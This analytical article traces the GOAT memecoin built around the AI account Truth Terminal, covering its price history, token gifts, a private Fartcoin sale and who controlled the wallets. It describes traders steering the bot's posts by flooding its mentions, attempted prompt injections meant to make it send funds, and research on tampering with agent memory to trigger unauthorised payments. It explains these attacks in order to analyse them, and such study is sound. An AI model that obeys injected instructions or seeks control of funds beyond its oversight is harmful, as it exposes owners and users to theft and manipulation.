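An anonymous user of pump.fun created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) on 10 October 2024, within about an hour of Truth Terminal posting the name. Six days later, the coin's market capitalisation (the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence) had risen from about $4,000 to $300 million. Truth Terminal's endorsement helped raise the price, though people who already owned the coin had worked to get that endorsement. Some later buyers wrongly thought the AI had created the coin.

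### The first three hours

The ID numbers of the posts on X give the order of events to the minute. The events took place on the afternoon of 10 October in New York, which was the morning of 11 October in New Zealand, where Ayrey lives.

| Event | UTC, 10 October | New York, 10 October | New Zealand, 11 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal posts the name "Goatseus Maximus" | 20:11 | 4:11 p.m. | 9:11 a.m. |
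| An X user links the new token to the account | 21:17 | 5:17 p.m. | 10:17 a.m. |
| Ayrey asks the model whether it endorses the token | 23:16 | 7:16 p.m. | 12:16 p.m. |
| Truth Terminal says yes | 23:28 | 7:28 p.m. | 12:28 p.m. |

According to Know Your Meme's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*, the first post read "I think I'm going to call them Goatseus Maximus", a pun on the gluteus maximus. In another post that day, the account promised to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus "until I manifest it into existence". CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024) reports that several users replied with the token's address and the words "Manifestation complete". The coin took its name from the 20:11 post and somebody had linked to it by 21:17, so its creator must have made it at some point in the 66 minutes between, at a cost of less than $2.

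Two hours after the link appeared, Ayrey publicly asked the model whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any. The model answered twelve minutes later. Its answer may have been a post calling Goatseus Maximus "a great meme that i am happy to see take off", which CoinDesk dates to 10 October.

The line that most reports quote, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana", probably came slightly later. (Solana is the blockchain that GOAT runs on and is unrelated to the newsletter writer of that name.) CoinDesk dates the post to 11 October and Know Your Meme to 10 October. Both are right if it went up after midnight UTC on the 11th, when it was still the evening of the 10th in America.

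The model had therefore invented the name, but it endorsed the coin only after strangers mentioned the coin and its operator asked for its opinion.

### The anonymous creator

Know Your Meme and *Goatseus Maximus*, a page on the price-tracking site CoinGecko, give the creator's pump.fun username as @EZX7c1. None of the reports connects that account to a named person. Fortune (2024) attributes the coin to an anonymous developer "known as Pump.fun", which confuses the website's name with the developer's.

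Ayrey is the obvious suspect because he ran the account that supplied the name and asked the question that produced the endorsement. Lazar also notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something of this kind. But he denied early on that he had created the token. In a post of 13 October, which ForkLog reproduces, he wrote that the bot "didn't actually make it" and that someone else had created it and then tagged the bot. He added that people were now making coins about his dog.

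His declared holdings are consistent with the denial. The 1.25 million tokens he reported are about 0.125% of the supply and would have cost around $5 at the launch price. A creator who expected an endorsement could have bought far more for a few hundred dollars. Blockworks estimates that Ayrey's and Truth Terminal's wallets together held about 0.3% of all GOAT, and describes all of it as gifts.

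None of this rules out a second wallet under another name, since anyone can open as many as they like. Still, the launch required no inside knowledge, because the name was public and the account was already known for its token plans. Making a coin on pump.fun was also cheap enough to try on a whim.

Ayrey's post implies that the coin's creator also tagged the bot, and DL News repeats this as fact. The evidence is weak. Know Your Meme identifies two accounts that tagged Truth Terminal with the coin on 10 October, and CoinDesk mentions several. Any of them could have belonged to an ordinary buyer hoping for publicity.

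### How the bot got its tokens

Truth Terminal posted a Solana wallet address on 12 October, according to Unchained, a crypto news site. Lazar explains that an X user had invited it to share one so it could receive some GOAT. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain analysis company Arkham, says the user prompted the bot "to create a wallet". The model could post an address, but somebody had to use proper software to generate the private key behind it. DL News concludes that this was apparently Ayrey.

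Users sent coins to the address. Within days, Arkham found about 1.93 million GOAT there, along with other memecoins whose owners may have wanted the same treatment.

Coinspeaker's *Autonomous AI Bot ‘Truth Terminal’ Made Over $500K from $20K Investment* (2024) says instead that people sent the wallet a fake version of GOAT, which the bot sold for $20,000 worth of the real one. That sum is possible, because it would have bought 1.93 million tokens at a market cap of about $10 million, which GOAT passed in its first days. But the model could not trade, so Ayrey would have had to make the sale. Coinspeaker credits the story to a post by Arkham, yet Arkham's article says only that users sent the tokens. It is more likely that the tokens were a gift, and this could be checked on the public ledger.

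### The price from launch to 2026

About a billion GOAT tokens exist, so a price of $0.50 means a market cap of about $500 million. The figures in the table below for the period after October 2024 come from CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*, a December article in Fortune (2024), and an automated market note by Byerly (2026), *Goatseus Maximus Reaches 1-Day Trading Volume of $3.21 Million (GOAT)*.

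| Date | Approximate market cap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, launch | $4,000 | Squiffs |
| 10 or 11 October, around the endorsement | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| Soon after the endorsement | $19 million | Squiffs |
| 15 October | $150 million | DL News |
| 16 October | $300 million | CoinDesk |
| 20 October | $520 million | Lazar |
| 21 October | $210 million | The Defiant |
| 24 October | $880 million | Unchained |
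| 17 November, the peak | $1.36 billion | CoinMarketCap |
| 19 December | $510 million | Fortune |
| 27 July 2026 | $13 million | Byerly |

GOAT fell 99%, from a peak of about $1.35 to 1.3 cents by July 2026. Most of the remaining trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that let people bet on the token's price without owning it. In a 2026 CoinGecko snapshot, taken when GOAT was at about 1.4 cents, their daily volume was 28 times that of ordinary purchases and sales.

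### What drove the rise

People who owned GOAT could profit by getting Truth Terminal to talk about it. Squiffs writes that traders "quickly coaxed" the account into discussing the coin, and CoinDesk says holders constantly tagged it until it began to respond. CoinDesk thinks their posts entered the model's training data, but posts that appeared in its prompt would have had this effect within minutes, without any retraining.

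A post about GOAT could raise the price and attract new holders, who then had the same reason to tag the bot. The account soon announced "i'm going to use this power to make you all rich". Later, when traders were trying the same thing with other coins, Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* compared the account to an augmented reality game.

CoinDesk puts GOAT's market cap at just over $1.8 million, already 450 times its launch value, before Truth Terminal "started posting about it on Oct. 11". The bot had answered yes by 23:28 UTC on 10 October, so the figure could come from shortly after its first answer. Either way, the first buyers acted before the formal endorsement, presumably betting that a bot that kept posting about goatse would endorse a coin named after one of its own posts. This early rise accounted for less than 1% of the value GOAT reached by 16 October.

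Lazar gives a larger role to automated accounts. X has swarms of bots that look for popular memes and promote coins based on them, and he thinks the rise came partly from their interaction with Truth Terminal and another AI account called Fi. One of the accounts that tagged Truth Terminal on the first day was @BondedPump, whose name suggests such a bot, though Know Your Meme does not say what it was. These accounts could help people find a new coin, but they promote so many that they can't explain why GOAT did so well. Somebody had also launched a coin in Fi's honour, and it failed.

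On 15 October an X account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes brought the story to a much wider audience. It posted that Andreessen had helped an AI "escape into the wild" and that the AI had now "spawned" a crypto worth $150 million. The bot's posts had inspired the coin, but many readers took "spawned" to mean that the bot had created it. DL News quotes one who wrote that the chatbot had "created its own crypto memecoin". The coin's price doubled by the end of the day.

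The viral post cannot explain the first $150 million. The mistaken belief that an AI made the coin may have contributed to it, since ForkLog reports that rumours of this also accompanied the earlier rise. Ayrey had corrected the rumours on 13 October, two days before the post, with little apparent effect. Traders also had a precedent for valuing a coin by its author. Squiffs notes that some compared GOAT with Turbo, launched in 2023 as the first memecoin designed entirely by an AI and worth $481 million by October 2024.

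One prominent buyer gave the false version of the story as his reason for buying. Arthur Hayes, a founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, had recently been cutting back on memecoins. DL News' *The mysterious AI memecoin GOAT soars 57%* quotes him as saying that he "immediately aped in", slang for buying in a hurry, when he heard about "an AI launching its own memecoin and religion". GOAT was then worth about $388 million after rising 58% in a day. Hayes is only one person, and someone who owns a coin has reasons to sound excited about it.

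The press spread the same story with varying care. DL News and CoinDesk pointed out that somebody else had made the coin, while Arkham called the bot "The First AI Millionaire" in a headline. It is hard to tell how much the coverage raised the price, because articles were usually written in response to a jump that had already happened. According to CoinDesk, traders also advertised GOAT as the first "VC-backed, AI-endorsed token", although Andreessen made his grant three months before the coin was created.

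GOAT also appealed to buyers for more ordinary reasons. Blockworks found that the ten largest holders owned only about 10% of the supply, so buyers had less reason to fear that one insider would sell everything at once. Kelly Ye, a portfolio manager with a financial stake in GOAT, told Unchained that the bot gave the coin a "sustained marketing engine" without paid influencers. She said the number of holders had grown from 4,000 to 40,000.

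The timing suggests that the bot's posts and the traders around it raised GOAT's market value into the tens of millions of dollars, and that the story of an AI with its own currency contributed more to the rise after that. But the two influences overlapped from the start, and nobody has measured their effects separately.

### The typing error

The account's typo of 20 October offers a better test of whether buyers cared who wrote the posts. In a post about meditating monks, Truth Terminal wrote "grouops" for "groups". "I've never seen an AI make a typo," one trader replied, and dozens of others voiced similar suspicions. The typo can be treated as a natural experiment, an event that happens to change one factor while leaving most others alone. It changed how many people believed that an AI was writing the posts. The coin's name, its supply and the joke behind it stayed the same, and so, as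 far as anyone knows, did the way the model produced its posts.

The price fell by at least half. The Defiant reports a drop of nearly 60%, to $0.21 on 21 October, while Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*, describes a fall from $0.40 to $0.20. The two reports probably use different starting points, since a fall from Lazar's first peak of $0.52 to $0.21 is about 60%. Some of the larger drop may therefore have happened before anyone noticed the typo. The Defiant's figure of "more than $150 million" lost is too low in either case, since the fall from $0.40 implies a loss of roughly $200 million and the fall from $0.52 implies roughly $310 million.

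After Ayrey explained why language models misspell words, GOAT recovered to $0.33 according to Hoang's report, or $0.39 according to The Defiant. Three days later it set a new record. The price fell when people doubted that an AI was behind the coin and recovered when they were reassured, so buyers seem to have been paying partly for the AI.

But GOAT was extremely volatile and often fell sharply without a typo. AMBCrypto's *Whale dumps 9.23M GOAT* links a fall of more than 20% around 24 October to one holder who sold tokens worth $7.13 million, less than 1% of the supply. The next day, The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) reported a fall of nearly 17% amid a wider decline in AI memecoins. The drop after the typo was much bigger than these, but it followed a first peak, which gave early buyers a strong reason to sell. A large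 sale that day could have started or deepened the drop.

Traders may have sold because they feared fraud, whether or not they cared about AI. If a person was secretly writing the posts, then Ayrey had misled them about the bot and might be misleading them about his tokens too. When he explained the spelling, Ayrey also disclosed his holdings, said he had made no trades with them and promised not to sell until he had published his plans for the project. The price may have recovered because buyers believed in the AI again, or because they no longer expected him to sell.

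Other traders may have had no view about the author and sold because they expected everyone else to sell. In that case, AI authorship still affected the price, but only through traders' guesses about what the next buyer would pay for.

The typo is therefore good evidence that belief in AI authorship supported GOAT's price, but it doesn't reliably show by how much, and it doesn't establish that 60% of the token's value came from that belief. Comparing GOAT with similar coins over the same hours would help remove the effect of the wider market, but none of the reports includes this comparison.

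### The Russell coin

On 23 October traders showed that they could get Truth Terminal to post about a coin it had no connection with. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, had asked the account on X whether it wanted its own wallet. It replied that he should "tell us about Russell first" and asked what species Russell was. Russell is Armstrong's dog, who had appeared in a wedding photo. A small memecoin, RUSSELL, is named after the dog and runs on Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase developed.

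The coin's price jumped at once. Arkham's *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024) identifies a trader who had bought $7,500 worth two minutes before the post and sold over the next two hours at a $20,000 profit. Alpher (2024), in *Crypto Traders Apparently Spam Truth Terminal Into Pumping Coin*, reproduces a post about another wallet that bought about a minute and a half before the reply and sold about the same time after it.

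Reports of how far RUSSELL rose range from 30% to 600%, mostly because they measure the rise at different times. Hoang (2024) reports in *Base Meme Coin Surges 600% After “Terminal of Truths” Mention* that the market cap briefly exceeded $10 million and was back at $1.9 million, or $0.0018 a token, a few hours later. The trader whom Arkham identified had paid about $0.00156 a token, which implies a market cap of roughly $1.65 million just before the post. The rise from that level to $10 million is about 500%. Hoang's 600% implies a slightly lower starting market cap of about $1.4 million, from which the later $1.9 million is a gain of about a third. The 500% and 600% figures therefore measure the rise to the peak, when hardly anyone would have managed to sell, while 30% is close to the gain that remained at the end of the day.

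The well-timed purchases led some people to suspect that a person with advance knowledge had written the reply. Ayrey said instead that people had spammed the word "Russell" in the account's mentions "and it picked it up". That would explain the timing, because a trader who planned to flood the mentions would have reason to buy first. Trades by someone who had seen the model's draft posts would look the same on the ledger, but there is no evidence that anyone made such trades.

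RUSSELL is in some ways clearer evidence than GOAT that the bot's posts moved prices. The reply didn't praise the coin, or even mention that there was one, and there was no viral news story that could also explain the rise. But most of the gain vanished within hours, while GOAT, which the bot kept bringing up and which had a story people wanted to repeat, kept rising for weeks.

Ayrey promised to add software between X and the model to detect attempts to manipulate it. One trader predicted that people would meanwhile exploit the weakness until the account produced "pure word salad".

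## How much were the tokens worth, and how much could be turned into cash?

Truth Terminal's tokens were worth more than $50 million on paper in January 2025. Most of that was Fartcoin, a memecoin its wallet had received as a gift three months earlier. Its holding of GOAT, the token that made the account famous, was never worth more than about $2.6 million. Ayrey sold roughly three quarters of the Fartcoin in a private deal that January. Those tokens were worth around $25 million at market prices, but he doesn't appear to have disclosed what the buyer paid.

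### Why strangers sent tokens

In mid-October 2024, Arkham valued the wallet's 1.93 million GOAT at $635,000 and everything else in it at about $21,000. By late October, according to Blockworks, the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them with no real value.

Arkham suspected that the senders were marketing their coins, and Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard. Traders were watching the address on the public ledger, so sending a coin there brought it to their attention.

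The advertising was cheap because a creator can give away a new coin before anyone has bid up its price. CoinMarketCap's *Fartcoin price* lists the coin's lowest price as about $0.0000047, on 18 October 2024. Truth Terminal received about 20 million Fartcoin, or 2% of the supply, which would have cost $94 at that price. The gift must have arrived the same day, because The Block reports that the wallet's Fartcoin surged in value that Friday.

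Ayrey unintentionally gave people another reason to send coins. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that he promised that October not to adjust the wallet's holdings until there was a transparent process for governing them. Tokens sent to the wallet would therefore stay off the market for a while, which suited the coin's other holders.

One gift to Truth Terminal, a coin called SCOOP, was quickly worth millions of dollars on paper. Fans searching the Infinite Backrooms logs had found an outline for a memecoin in which a character named Tim wanted half the supply, to fund something called Forrest Frens and a film about goatse. Somebody promptly created the coin and sent that half to Truth Terminal. Blockworks valued the gift at over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later that day, a fall of 37%. Even the lower figure was well above the value of the wallet's GOAT, then about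 $1.5 million.

Truth Terminal's $7 million gain that morning and $2.6 million loss by the afternoon were only on paper. Both were calculated by applying SCOOP's trading price to half of the total supply, an amount nobody had offered to buy.

### The value on paper

Paper value is the number of tokens held multiplied by the latest price. Anyone can calculate it from the public ledger, which is one reason the press reported it so often.

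The Fartcoin gift explains why accounts differ on how the bot became a millionaire. The Block credits the surge in Fartcoin on 18 October, while Lazar credits GOAT, which reached $0.52 two days later. Both can be right. The wallet's GOAT was worth about $580,000 at the 16 October price of about $0.30, so 20 million Fartcoin at just over two cents each would have taken the total past $1 million. By 20 October, the GOAT alone was worth over $1 million.

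Fartcoin then rose far more than GOAT did. People could claim the first tokens by submitting fart jokes, according to CoinGecko's *Fartcoin*, which gives the coin's highest price as $2.48. CoinMarketCap gives $2.61, on 19 January 2025, and BeInCrypto's *FARTCOIN Tumbles 66% From All-Time High, Eyes More Declines* gives $2.74. The sites probably draw on different exchanges. Truth Terminal's 20 million Fartcoin were therefore worth between $50 million and $55 million at the peak. GOAT had fallen to about 27 cents by then, so the original 1.93 million GOAT were worth about $500,000, or 1% as much.

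The sale took most of the Fartcoin out of the wallet, but Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, still counts more than 500 kinds of token, valued at $43 million on 23 January. Over $25 million of this was 90,000 units of a coin called BORI, at an implied price of about $278 each. No large sale of BORI at that price has been reported, and without BORI the total drops to about $18 million.

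In the table below, the January price of GOAT comes from CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025), and the final price of Fartcoin from CurrencyBeacon's *FARTCOIN Historical USD Price*.

| Date | Holding | Price per token | Paper value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2024 | 1.93 million GOAT | $0.33 | $635,000 | Arkham |
| 18 October 2024 | 20 million Fartcoin | $0.0000047 (the lowest price) | $94 | CoinMarketCap |
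| 20 October 2024 | 1.93 million GOAT | $0.52 | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| Late October 2024 | Half of all SCOOP | Not reported | $7 million, then $4.4 million | Blockworks |
| 17 November 2024 | 1.93 million GOAT | $1.35 (the peak) | $2.6 million | CoinGecko, CoinMarketCap |
| 19 January 2025 | 20 million Fartcoin | $2.48 (the peak) | $50 million | CoinGecko, CoinMarketCap |
| 23 January 2025 | 5.1 million Fartcoin | $1.45 | $7.4 million | Vasileva |
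| 23 January 2025 | 90,000 BORI | $278 | Over $25 million | Vasileva |
| 23 January 2025 | About 5 million GOAT | $0.32 | $1.6 million | Vasileva, CoinGape |
| 1 November 2026 | 5.1 million Fartcoin, if unsold | $0.12 | $630,000 | CurrencyBeacon |

### What a large sale brings in

New memecoins trade mainly on automated exchanges, where traders buy from and sell to a pool of assets rather than another person. The pool holds the token and a second asset used to pay for it. On Solana the second asset is usually the blockchain's own currency, but it is simpler to think of it as dollars. Software sets the price based on how much of each asset is in the pool.

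Suppose the pool contains x tokens and y dollars. The current price is y/x. In the standard design, fees aside, the software accepts any trade that leaves x multiplied by y unchanged. If someone sells q tokens to the pool, its stock of tokens grows to x + q, so its stock of dollars has to shrink to xy/(x + q). The seller receives the difference:

y − xy/(x + q) = y·q/(x + q)

This is always less than y, because a seller can't take out more dollars than the pool contains.

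A hypothetical holder has 500 million tokens priced at one cent, for a paper value of $5 million. The pool contains 50 million tokens and $500,000. Selling everything at once returns $500,000 × 500/550, or about $455,000, which is 9% of the paper value. The first 50 million tokens bring in $250,000 and the last 50 million only about $4,500. The sale lowers the price by more than 99%, which also hurts everyone else who owns the coin. Vasileva similarly says that Ayrey couldn't have sold most of Truth Terminal's collection quickly without more or less destroying the coins' value.

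A seller receives x/(x + q) of the tokens' paper value, where x is the number of tokens already in the pool and q is the number sold. The formula doesn't include the amount of money in the pool, so it gives an upper limit for SCOOP even without that figure. If Truth Terminal had half the supply, the pool had at most the other half, and selling the whole gift at once could have returned no more than 50% of its paper value. Reaching 50% would have required every other SCOOP token to be in the pool, matched by $4.4 million in cash. For a coin that new, the share was probably far lower.

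GOAT was much easier to sell, because the original gift was only about 0.2% of the supply. Lazar guessed in October 2024 that the wallet could probably sell a good part of its GOAT without moving the price, and later figures support this. DexPaprika's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*, which tracks automated exchanges, shows about $578,000 in all the Solana pools for GOAT when the whole supply was valued at $13.2 million. If half of that value was in GOAT, the pools held about 22 million tokens. Selling the original 1.93 million tokens into them would have returned about 92% of their paper value, even after a 99% fall in the price.

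That estimate treats many pools as one. Several of them pair GOAT with another memecoin, such as GIGA or POPCAT, so a seller would receive that coin and have to sell it too. Some also use a variant of the rule, which concentrates the money near the current price and helps small sales more than very large ones.

The formula also assumes a single sale. An owner could instead sell a little at a time and let new buyers put money back into the pool. That would have been harder for Truth Terminal than for most owners, because many traders were watching its wallet. Once they saw it selling, they would have had good reason to sell before it finished.

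### The private sale of January 2025

Ayrey avoided the pools by selling over the counter, agreeing a price directly with one buyer. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) summarises his post about the deal. In early January, he and Truth Terminal's finance committee discussed how to manage the wallet's assets without disturbing the markets for them. An anonymous buyer then offered to buy some of the Fartcoin, and they accepted. The summary does not include the model's opinion of the sale.

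The buyer had to agree not to sell in a way that would affect the market price. Vasileva describes this as a duty to hold the tokens for the long term, which is a stronger promise. Outsiders could not easily check whether the buyer kept its word, since they didn't know who the buyer was. None of the reports mentions a penalty for breaking the agreement.

The sale went through at about midday GMT on 21 January, two days after Fartcoin's peak. Vasileva reports that 15 million tokens left the wallet and that about 5.1 million remained at a new address. (The article says 5.1 billion, but only a billion Fartcoin exist, and the stated value of $7.4 million fits 5.1 million.)

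The figure most often attached to the deal is $25 million. *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* (Amaral, 2025) traces it to rumours that a "suspected" human operator had quietly cashed out. Dividing $25 million by 15 million tokens gives $1.67 each. Fartcoin was at $1.45 on 23 January after falling 13% in a day, so it had been at about $1.67 the day before. The rumoured figure therefore looks like the number of tokens sold multiplied by a recent market price. That makes it a fair estimate of what the tokens were worth on paper, but not a record of what the buyer paid.

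The payment could have been quite different. Someone who buys 15 million tokens at once and promises not to sell them quickly risks a fall in the price, and would normally expect a discount. A 20% discount, for example, would have reduced $25 million to $20 million. The payment also depends on when the two sides fixed the price. CoinGape says the offer came several days before the announcement, and in that week the market value of 15 million Fartcoin ranged from $37 million at the peak to $22 million on 23 January.

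ChainCatcher also reports Ayrey saying that the foundation he set up to hold the assets could now afford to hire a team, give grants and buy graphics processors. This suggests the sale raised a substantial sum, though a few million dollars would have covered all of this.

Selling on the open market would probably have raised less than the paper value too. CoinMarketCap's 2026 page lists the money available for trading Fartcoin as 6.64% of its market capitalisation. If the ratio was similar in January 2025 and half of that money was in Fartcoin, the trading pools held around 33 million tokens. Selling 15 million at once would have raised about $17 million, or 69% of their paper value, and cut the price by about half. The remaining 5.1 million tokens would also have lost about half their value. This calculation is rough because the ratio may have changed a lot and buyers on conventional exchanges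 would have absorbed part of the sale. But it suggests that Ayrey could have given the buyer a fairly large discount and still done better than if he had sold the tokens all at once on the market.

### How the market reacted

Fartcoin fell when Ayrey announced the sale on 23 January, by 13% over 24 hours according to Amaral and by over 16% according to CoinGape. The sale had put no tokens on the open market and was already two days old, so the news must have mattered more than the transfer. But some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, because Fartcoin had lost about a third of its value between its peak and the day before the announcement, and CoinGape notes that the wider crypto market was falling too.

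According to Amaral, many traders saw the sale as a betrayal, and it revived doubts about whether an AI was really behind the account. The sale was poor evidence on that question, because Ayrey had said in October that he managed the wallet, and a person can sell a language model's tokens whether or not the model writes its own posts. Any traders who had relied on his promise to leave the holdings alone had better grounds for complaint. Whether he broke that promise depends on whether the finance committee counted as the transparent process he had described.

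GOAT rose 16% to about $0.32 in a falling market because Ayrey had announced that he had spent part of the proceeds on GOAT and planned to hold it long term. His own 1.25 million tokens gained about $55,000 on paper that day. CoinGape reports that he also committed to donating them to Truth Terminal once it was practical, without giving a date.

Ayrey did not say how much GOAT he had bought, but one reported trade may be a clue. CoinGape and Vasileva both describe a large holder who swapped $1.2 million worth of Fartcoin for GOAT, and Vasileva adds that many people connected the trade with Truth Terminal. CoinGape puts the amount received at 3.07 million GOAT. Added to the original 1.93 million, that makes exactly 5 million, or 0.5% of the supply, which is the share Vasileva gives for Truth Terminal after the sale. However, Vasileva places the swap soon after the announcement, by which time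 Ayrey had already made at least some of his purchases. If the link is real, the swap would have used only about 5% of the rumoured $25 million.

### The tax problem

Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without giving Ayrey an outsized tax bill based on the tokens' paper value.

The danger comes from the delay between the valuation and the sale. If a tax office treated 20 million Fartcoin as income at the peak price and charged 30%, the owner would owe about $15 million. Tokens kept until 1 November 2026 would have been worth about $2.5 million, only a sixth of the bill. With a coin like SCOOP, the owner might not have been able to raise the money even on the day of the valuation. The rate and the rule are illustrative, and Vasileva doesn't say what Ayrey owed or to which country.

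Strangers could therefore expose Ayrey to a tax risk by sending him tokens he hadn't asked for. That risk also gave him a reason to sell some Fartcoin while its price was high, although none of the reports gives tax as the motive for the January sale.

### What was left by late 2026

Neither Ayrey nor the foundation appears to have published a balance for 2026. Orb's *TruthTerminal Truth Collective Multisig Transaction History*, a page on a site for browsing the Solana ledger, identifies one address as belonging to the project. Anyone can look up the tokens at that address, but the total would leave out any money in a bank or coins at other addresses.

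If nobody has sold the tokens left in the wallet after the sale, its 5.1 million Fartcoin were worth about $630,000 on 1 November 2026, when the coin closed at just over 12 cents, about 95% below its peak. Its five million GOAT would add about $66,000 at DexPaprika's price of 1.3 cents. Under the same assumptions about the pools as before, a quick sale of both would return roughly $600,000. BORI and the hundreds of smaller coins would add to that, but their 2025 valuations are no guide to what a buyer would pay now.

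By late 2026, the 15 million Fartcoin that Ayrey sold would have been worth $1.8 million, down from about $25 million at the time of the deal. Even at a steep discount, the private sale probably brought in several times the later value. The amount left depends on what the foundation has spent.

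## Who held the keys, and who could decide to spend?

Andy Ayrey held the keys and decided what happened to the money. He had created the bitcoin wallet that received Marc Andreessen's $50,000. In a statement that IQ.wiki dates to 21 October 2024, he said he also managed the Solana wallet to which strangers were sending tokens. He planned to transfer the wallet to a legal entity designed around Truth Terminal's needs, a "trust or similar" in ChainCatcher's translation. In January 2025 he announced a foundation. The model could generate requests, and Ayrey sometimes carried them out, but nothing suggests that it could ever move a coin without a person's help.

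### Why nobody could trick the bot into paying

Lazar says many people tried to make Truth Terminal send them money. They used prompt injection, which means putting an instruction in text a model will read, hoping the model follows it. The account read some of its mentions and direct messages, so an attacker could write one telling it to transfer its GOAT to a given address. Lazar calls these attempts pointless because the model could act only through Ayrey, who was presumably harder to fool.

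To make a transfer, wallet software uses the private key to compute a digital signature from the payment details. The computers that maintain the ledger check the signature against the sending address and reject the payment if it doesn't match. A language model only produces text. If Truth Terminal had written "sending you 100,000 GOAT now", the sentence might have appeared on X, but no tokens would have moved. Its imaginary terminal had a command for posting but, as far as anyone has reported, none for signing. An attacker would have needed the model to write something that persuaded Ayrey to make the payment himself.

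A bot is much easier to rob if it has a working connection to a wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on ElizaOS, a toolkit for building crypto agents, in which small changes to an agent's stored memory could make it send payments nobody had authorised. Truth Terminal reread its old conversations and took in strangers' posts, so it would have been an easy target. Traders had already got it to talk about Armstrong's dog by filling its mentions with the word "Russell". If Ayrey had let it sign transfers, they might soon have emptied the wallet. His custody protected the money from the model's readers, though it also limited the model's independence.

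### Key, ownership, decision and benefit

One person may be able to move "the bot's money" while another legally owns it and a third benefits from it. With a child's trust fund, for example, the bank can move the money, the trustee legally owns it and decides how to invest it, and the child benefits. On a blockchain, anyone who has the private key can move the money, including a thief. The table gives the most likely arrangement at each stage.

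| Period | Private key | Legal ownership | Decision to spend | Intended beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, bitcoin grant | Ayrey | Probably Ayrey | Ayrey | Ayrey and his project |
| October 2024, gifts of tokens | Ayrey | Unsettled, most likely Ayrey | Ayrey | Truth Terminal, under Ayrey's stated plan |
| After 29 October 2024 | Whoever set up the new wallets | Unchanged by the move | Probably Ayrey | Truth Terminal |
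| January 2025 | People acting for the foundation | The foundation, if the transfer took legal effect | Ayrey and a finance committee | Truth Terminal, under the foundation's mission |
| 2026 | Unclear, possibly several people | The foundation, if it still exists | Unclear | Truth Terminal |

Ownership is the least certain point. Andreessen said that he had sent his grant to the account "and its creator", which makes Ayrey the natural owner of the bitcoin. People sent the tokens to an address that the public knew as the bot's, but a model can't legally receive a gift, so the tokens most plausibly became Ayrey's, perhaps with a duty to use them for the purpose he had described.

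The model had some influence over decisions. Lazar describes Ayrey as its "proxy agent", who acted on its behalf after consulting it, and Ayrey told CIP that the model had persuaded him to do things for it. But Ayrey chose when to consult it and which of its answers to treat as its wishes. Its stated wishes varied so much that he still had a lot of freedom after consulting it.

### Ayrey's own GOAT

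Ayrey also owned 1.25 million GOAT himself, compared with the 1.93 million in Truth Terminal's wallet. He said in his October statement that other people had given him the tokens and that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers. The Defiant valued his holding at $490,000 at the time. It would have been worth about $1.7 million at GOAT's peak in November and about $16,000 in July 2026.

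This gave him a conflict of interest, because he could influence what the account posted about GOAT and he decided whether its wallet would sell any. Either could change the price of his own tokens, and he would know about a post or sale before anyone else. He acknowledged the problem, writing that he knew too much about the system's inner workings for trading to be fair.

He promised not to sell until he had published his plans for the project. This addressed the most obvious danger, that he would use the bot to raise the price and then sell to its followers. But he could still gain from a higher price by selling later. He also gave no date for the plans and would decide himself when they were ready. Outsiders could watch any wallet they knew was his, but not one he hadn't disclosed.

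The conflict of interest became more serious in January 2025, when Ayrey spent some of the proceeds of the Fartcoin sale on GOAT. He was using money held in Truth Terminal's name to buy a token that he owned himself, and the price rose. Trust law in English-speaking countries generally forbids a trustee to act with such a conflict unless the trust's terms, the beneficiaries or a court permit it. There is no evidence that Ayrey bought GOAT to enrich himself, and it was an obvious coin for the project to hold. Donating his own tokens to Truth Terminal, as he had committed to do, would have removed most of the conflict. Still, someone who disagreed with him about GOAT's prospects should probably have had a say in the purchase.

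### The offer from Coinbase

Truth Terminal first answered the wallet offer from Coinbase's Brian Armstrong with a question about his dog. On 23 October 2024, it wrote, "I have no personal autonomy because I have no wallet," and asked Armstrong to help set one up. Armstrong replied that he could, but said, "I need to send you some private info". Ayrey then told the model who Armstrong was and asked whether it would consider the proposal. The model hadn't answered when CryptoSlate published *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto*, and no later report describes a wallet resulting from the offer.

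Armstrong probably had no way to send the model anything private. Ayrey had the log-ins to its X account, so he could have read any direct message sent there. The model might also have publicly posted any secret in the text it was continuing. The most likely result would have been another wallet that Ayrey controlled, which strangers might also have been able to access.

The model's complaint was accurate in one respect, because it couldn't spend any of the nearly $10 million that CryptoSlate reported was in "its" wallet. But Armstrong had just asked about a wallet, and a character that often wrote about wanting freedom would naturally connect the wallet with freedom, so the complaint doesn't mean that the model had worked out its legal and technical position.

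A wallet would not have made Truth Terminal autonomous. Allen and colleagues list the idea that a wallet makes an AI autonomous among the common misconceptions about AI and crypto, and they distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An AI system has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns rather than following fixed rules. It has execution autonomy if outsiders can't tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, but it does provide automation, because it lets a program make payments without a person approving each one. With a wallet from Coinbase, Truth Terminal might have been able to buy things, but Ayrey could still have changed its prompt, discarded its answers or switched it off.

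### The hijacking of Ayrey's account

Six days later, on 29 October, someone hijacked Ayrey's own X account and used it to sell a fake token, making about $600,000. Truth Terminal's funds were then moved to new wallets.

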